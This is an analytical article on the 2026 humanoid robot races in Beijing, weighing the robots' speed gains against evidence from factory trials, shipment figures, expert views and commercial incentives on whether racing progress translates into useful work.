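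In 2026 every flat race was fully autonomous. Only the 100 and 400 m obstacle races allowed remote control, according to 刘, and an operator could give the robot a single command at the start. Before each race, officials checked the robot's autonomy, height and soles, which had to be rubber without spikes. The Beijing News does not explain how officials ruled out a hidden radio link.

The change was also practical, because nobody can run beside a robot that averages more than 10 metres a second. Operators ran beside their robots in 2025, and an H1 lost time in the 1,500 m when it collided with another team's operator.

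X-Humanoid also replaced its navigation method. In 2025 Tiangong Ultra followed the painted lane lines. In 2026 it located itself on a map, so it could run at full speed without tracking the lines. The rule change makes the 400 and 1,500 m ratios more impressive, because the 2026 winners gave up an aid that Unitree had considered faster.

Robots still coordinate poorly with one another. X-Humanoid's Tiangong team won the 4 × 100 m relay in 4:11.44 and was the only team to complete the race and reach the final. A single Tiangong Ultra ran the same distance in 38 seconds. Team member Shan Songjunjie told Global Times that the baton exchange was among the hardest parts, because large robots following preset paths at speed could easily collide on a track 2.1 m wide.

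### A larger field, but few finishers

The Games grew from 280 teams and more than 500 robots in 2025 to 666 teams and 2,056 robots in 2026, and from 26 events to 51. These totals include football, dancing and household tasks, so they are a poor measure of how many teams can build a fast runner. Some of the growth also came from robot makers organising teams. Wang Haihua, deputy general manager of X-Humanoid, told Beijing Youth Daily that X-Humanoid and its partners had organised more than 60 teams with nearly 200 robots, about a tenth of the field.

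Not every robot matched the leaders' improvement. In the 1,500 m, six robots beat the human record, according to The Beijing News. The seventh and last finisher, GMO's G1, was more than a minute slower than the 2025 winner.

GMO counted 35 entrants, of which seven finished, a completion rate of 20 per cent compared with 46 per cent in the half marathon. Under the constant-risk model used for the road races, this implies a failure about every 0.9 km, compared with every 27 km in April. The comparison is unfair to the track robots because they ran closer to their limits, all had to steer themselves, and Wang Haihua says the organisers had cut the time limits sharply. Some may also have left their lane or never started. Still, the result suggests that a fast winning time is not good evidence that a robot is reliable.

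A sprinting robot can also break down right after the finish line without affecting its result. Xinhua reports that robots collapsed one after another following the 100 m final and that some left on stretchers. An X-Humanoid developer told Yicai that the padded wall was too close to the finish line for the robots to stop, and that in training they could slow down and stay upright. A robot running at 12 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 36 m to stop.

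### How far the track ratios can be trusted

The 2025 baselines were easy to beat. One of Unitree's operators told 北京日报 that the H1 in the 1,500 m had no special modifications, and Wang Xingxing said it had not reached its top speed of 5 metres a second. Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026) describes the 2026 Tiangong Ultra as tailored for track events. Part of the ratio therefore reflects the difference between a general-purpose robot and one built for racing.

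The measured improvement also depends on which runs are compared. Tiangong Ultra's best 100 m time fell from 9.39 to 8.64 seconds in five days, a 9 per cent rise in speed. Its engineers may have tuned it between rounds, or the best time may have improved because several robots made many attempts. Penalties can also change the rankings. In the 400 m for robots up to 1.4 m tall, the fastest finisher ran 44.80 seconds but dropped to third after a 30-second penalty, according to Yicai, and Tiangong Omni won in 45.66 seconds.

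The size classes do not affect the main comparison, because the H1 and Tiangong Ultra are both about 1.8 m tall. None of these problems is large enough to explain a doubling of speed at three distances, but they could easily explain the differences between the ratios of 2.3, 2.6 and 2.8. The gain itself is therefore much more certain than its apparent growth with distance.

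## What experts infer about useful work

Honor, the race organisers and several researchers argue that faster running will help humanoid robots do useful work. Their argument combines four claims:

- Racing leads engineers to build motors, joints, cooling systems and batteries that last longer.
- Robots built for work can use the same parts.
- Weak or short-lived parts are what hold working robots back.
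- Robots with better parts will work well enough for customers to pay for them.

The 2026 race is good evidence that legs and their motors now survive heavier use. Factory trials suggest that hands and judgement limit working robots more than legs do.

### The case for racing

Honor's Du Xiaodi acknowledged to Reuters that running faster "may not seem meaningful at first". He expects the gains in structural reliability and cooling to reach industrial robots eventually, but told the Associated Press only that some of the technology "might be transferred".

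Zhao Mingguo of Tsinghua University told China Today that robots are quickly becoming more stable and lasting longer on their batteries, and that autonomous movement and outdoor use are maturing. The organisers list five abilities that the race tests, none of which involves hands: motion control, autonomous navigation, endurance and heat removal, adapting to the environment, and reliability.

Zhou Changjiu is a vice president of the RoboCup Federation, which runs robot football competitions. He told Sun and colleagues that marathons test battery endurance and energy management, while football also tests intelligence, manipulation, safety and cost.

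Jonathan Hurst, who co-created Cassie and co-founded the warehouse-robot company Agility Robotics, values the race mainly for the interest it creates. He told Scientific American that few people noticed when Cassie ran 5 km with a learned gait in 2021, and that teams around the world now reproduce the method at a fraction of the cost. He compares dismissing the racing robots to complaining that the first cars couldn't fly. But his own company has spent much of the past two years getting one robot to operate safely in a warehouse.

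### The case against

Rodney Brooks called the race "just a stupid publicity stunt". He argues that people see a robot do one thing well and assume it has the general ability of a person who can do the same. A person who runs a half marathon can probably also carry a box upstairs, but engineers can build a robot that only runs, such as Lightning, which has no hands.

Brooks also says the race shows nothing about how safe the robots are around people, whom the organisers kept in a separate lane. A 62 kg robot running at 7 metres a second has about 1,500 joules of kinetic energy, 49 times as much as at a walking pace of 1 metre a second.

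Hurst shares some of this concern. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), he said that a dancing humanoid misleads viewers more than a robot arm making the same movement.

Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks household events at the World Humanoid Robot Games reveal more than the sprints do. To load a dishwasher, a robot has to see each object, judge how hard to grip it and plan where to put it. The hardest part, he writes, is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next. A running robot also has to correct mistakes, but its goal stays the same and it can usually correct them by adjusting where it steps.

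Knowledge of a household task transfers only partly between robots. An article on interest.co.nz explains that one robot can pass on what a well-folded shirt looks like, but the next has to make the fold with its own hands, joints and cameras.

Alan Fern commented on both races. Before the 2025 race, he said that the robots' AI had improved little since 2021, as Ngo reports, and he called the half marathon a "hardware robustness problem", as quoted by ZME Science. Smithsonian magazine's *Humanoid Robots Just Raced Alongside Human Runners in a World-First Half-Marathon* reports that he would have bet that no robot would finish and was impressed when some did. In 2026, he credited the improvement to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment" and saw no scientific advance in how robots walk. Fern had underestimated the hardware, but he still didn't think that running showed much about useful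 work.

Yanran Ding went further and said that hardware is no longer the limit. That may be true of legs, but it is too strong for hands, since UBTech, a large Shenzhen maker of factory humanoids, still needed a person to change its Walker robot's hand for different tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026).

Responding to the criticism that Chinese robots "can only sing and dance", UBTech executive Jiao Jichao told Sun and colleagues that this was a temporary stage. He said customers do pay for performances, and that UBTech's robots had entered production lines on a small scale. Sales and factory trials are a better test of his claims than any race.

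### Who bought humanoid robots in 2025

Companies shipped between 13,000 and 17,000 humanoid robots in 2025, depending on who counted:

- The research firm Omdia estimated about 13,000, including 5,168 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTech (TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026)).
- Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installed, as IIoT World reports.
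- Yang and Li give about 17,000 shipped, without naming the source.

The counts may differ partly because firms define a humanoid differently. For example, AgiBot's range includes robots on wheels, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, cited in Siemens' *The Rise of Embodied AI* (2026). Even the highest humanoid count is only about 3 per cent of that number.

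Most of the humanoids did not go to factories. Unitree earned 73.6 per cent of its humanoid revenue from research and education and only about 9 per cent from industrial uses, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. UBTech, which focuses more on industry, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids for 820 million yuan, or about 760,000 yuan each, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). The reported growth rate implies that UBTech sold three the year before.

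UBTech told the Financial Times that it delivered 500 factory humanoids in 2025, less than half of its full-size humanoid sales. In the same report, Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis said most humanoids in China were in government-sponsored research centres and their numbers meant little for commercial use.

### What robots achieved in factory trials

The longest well-documented trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the American company Figure ran its Figure 02 robots for 11 months. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots worked ten-hour shifts, placing sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, they loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours.

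Figure set targets of 84 seconds per cycle, more than 99 per cent correct placement and no human interventions, but didn't include the results in its account. At three parts per cycle, the robots completed about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of running time. They may have spent much of that time waiting for the line, so the difference from the 84-second target doesn't prove that they were slow. However, BMW's logistics vice president, Ulrich Wieland, said in August 2026 that the humanoids at the plant were "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026).

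Xiaomi's humanoid raised its success rate at loading nuts in the company's car factory from 90.2 to 98 per cent in four months, one percentage point below human workers (TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026)). The robot therefore still fails twice as often as a person. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that Xiaomi gave no cycle time, uptime or number of parts. The factory produces a car every 76 seconds, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*.

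Four more trials provide useful figures. AgiBot's G2 handled up to 310 units an hour on a production line, according to a company release distributed by AAP. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) covers a sewing-factory robot from Aitu and an eight-hour trial of the G2, though it names the G2's maker as PIABOT Robotics. Siemens tested a robot from the British company Humanoid for two weeks at its factory in Erlangen, Germany.

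The table converts the success rates into the average time between failed tasks. The Xiaomi row assumes one nut-loading task per car.

| Robot | Task | Success rate | Pace | Time between failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid's HMND 01 | Moving storage boxes | Over 90% | 60 an hour | At least 10 minutes |
| Aitu's robot | Separating pieces of fabric | 97% | Unpublished | One failure in 33 pieces |
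| Xiaomi's humanoid | Loading nuts | 98% | One every 76 seconds | About 1 hour |
| AgiBot G2, April release | Production-line handling | Over 99.9% | Up to 310 an hour | At least 3 hours |
| G2, eight-hour trial | Electronics manufacturing | 2,283 out of 2,283 | 285 an hour | No failure in 8 hours |

All of these figures come from companies that build or use the robots. Eight hours without an error is impressive, but a robot that failed on average once every 760 tasks, or 2.7 hours, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. A failed task also differs from a breakdown, since the robot may try again. None of these companies has published the average number of hours between breakdowns. AgiBot comes closest, reporting that it lost less than 4 per cent of the time over more than 140 hours, which would be under six hours of downtime.

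How fast the robots work compared with people depends heavily on the task. A G2 took as little as 12.9 seconds to tap holes in a seat-belt part, compared with about 18 for a worker. UBTech's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said the Walker S2 was only 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human, and only in tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Tam had an incentive to give a higher number, so his estimate is more convincing than most. A robot at 40 per cent could still match a person's eight-hour shift by working for 20 hours, if the work continues overnight and the robot rarely needs help.

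The G2 and the HMND 01 both move on wheels, so some of the best results did not depend on progress in running. Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, has said that hands are useful in a factory but that "it's not clear that legs are". Xinhua reports that walking and navigation are maturing, while grasping, turning and assembling objects remain harder.

Homes are harder still. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The improvement came from training data, and the article doesn't mention stronger motors.

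### Orders and plans are not deployments

UBTech aims to produce 10,000 humanoids in 2026, 20 times the number of factory robots it delivered in 2025, but a production target doesn't show that customers have work for the robots. UBTech announced an agreement to supply Airbus, but Airbus described the collaboration as "a very early concept testing phase". MERICS, a German think tank on China, concludes in *UBTech* that the company's partnerships with large technology firms have been limited to pilots and concept tests.

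American announcements need the same care. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)). China's industry ministry has a programme to build the capacity to deploy 10,000 robots by the end of 2026, a goal China could reach with far fewer robots at work.

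Galaxea AI's marketing director told China Today that the company had already filled thousands of orders for robots that move, grasp and pack objects, but did not say how many were still in use. In June 2026, eight AgiBot robots worked around the clock for six days on a tablet production line, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). This was real production work, but it was described there as "prototype validation".

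Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 testing robots on individual tasks and to start using them for several coordinated tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030. He sells such robots, so his timetable is more likely to be too optimistic than too cautious.

### Policy, publicity and share sales

The organisers have an interest in a spectacular race. E-Town has attracted more than 300 companies working on robots and related AI, and the race advertises the zone to others. Jiang Guangzhi, who heads Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, told Yang and Li that the city wants humanoids to become an economic pillar, as smartphones and connected cars did. The national government first included "embodied intelligence", its term for AI in physical machines, in its annual work report in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass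 deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026).

Robot makers also need investors. In August 2026, the month it released a video of its new sprinter, Unitree began pricing its share sale at an expected valuation of more than $5.9 billion. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that about 2.0 billion yuan of the proceeds will go to AI models for robots and 1.1 billion to robot bodies. This spending plan supports the critics' view that intelligence is the larger remaining problem. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that by late September, Chinese regulators were slowing a rush of share sales by humanoid makers.

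These incentives encourage companies to build specialised runners rather than slower robots with good hands, and to disclose a success rate rather than a full list of stoppages. The incentives don't make the race times false, because the organisers timed the robots in public with chips and mats. TechRepublic pointed out that a 21 km outdoor race exposes problems that a polished demonstration can hide.

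Publicity could help working robots by making parts cheaper. The joint maker EYOU sold 95,000 joints in China in 2025 and expects to sell more than a million in 2026, mainly because of demand for entertainment robots. According to Siemens's summary of a Barclays report, Barclays estimates that actuators make up about half the cost of producing a humanoid. Factory robots often need different gearboxes, so they would benefit from only some of the savings.

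### Which race results carry over to work

A half marathon gives some evidence of how long a robot's joints would last at work. Figure estimates that its robots at BMW took 1.2 million steps, or about 9,600 per ten-hour shift. At three steps a second, Lightning took about 9,100 in its winning run. The race therefore involves about as many steps as one factory shift, with much greater force on each. It is a good test of leg strength but a poor test of wear over months. It also puts little load on the forearm, the part that failed most often at BMW.

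Heat removal has a clearer use, because a motor heats up when it holds a weight, even if it doesn't move. Holding a 10 kg box 40 cm in front of the shoulders takes 39 N·m of torque for as long as the robot carries it. Pumped liquid could cool the shoulder motors as it cools Lightning's motors, but a robot standing at a workbench doesn't get the airflow that running provides to cool the radiator. Space is another obstacle. Figure says the forearm was difficult to design partly because so much had to fit into it and partly because of heat.

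Quick battery changes are useful for round-the-clock work. The racing robots relied on staff to change their batteries, but UBTech's Walker S2 can already change its own.

The ability to recover from a stumble would help a robot carry loads across an uneven floor. A slow-moving robot should also have more torque to spare for recovery than one at racing speed. But the race doesn't show whether a robot can protect a nearby person when it falls, or keep hold of its load.

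Top speed has no clear bearing on factory work. Figure's robots, which loaded parts at BMW, covered about 320 km in 1,250 hours, an average of 0.26 km/h. Lightning, which could not have done that work, would cover the same distance in 13 hours at its half-marathon pace.
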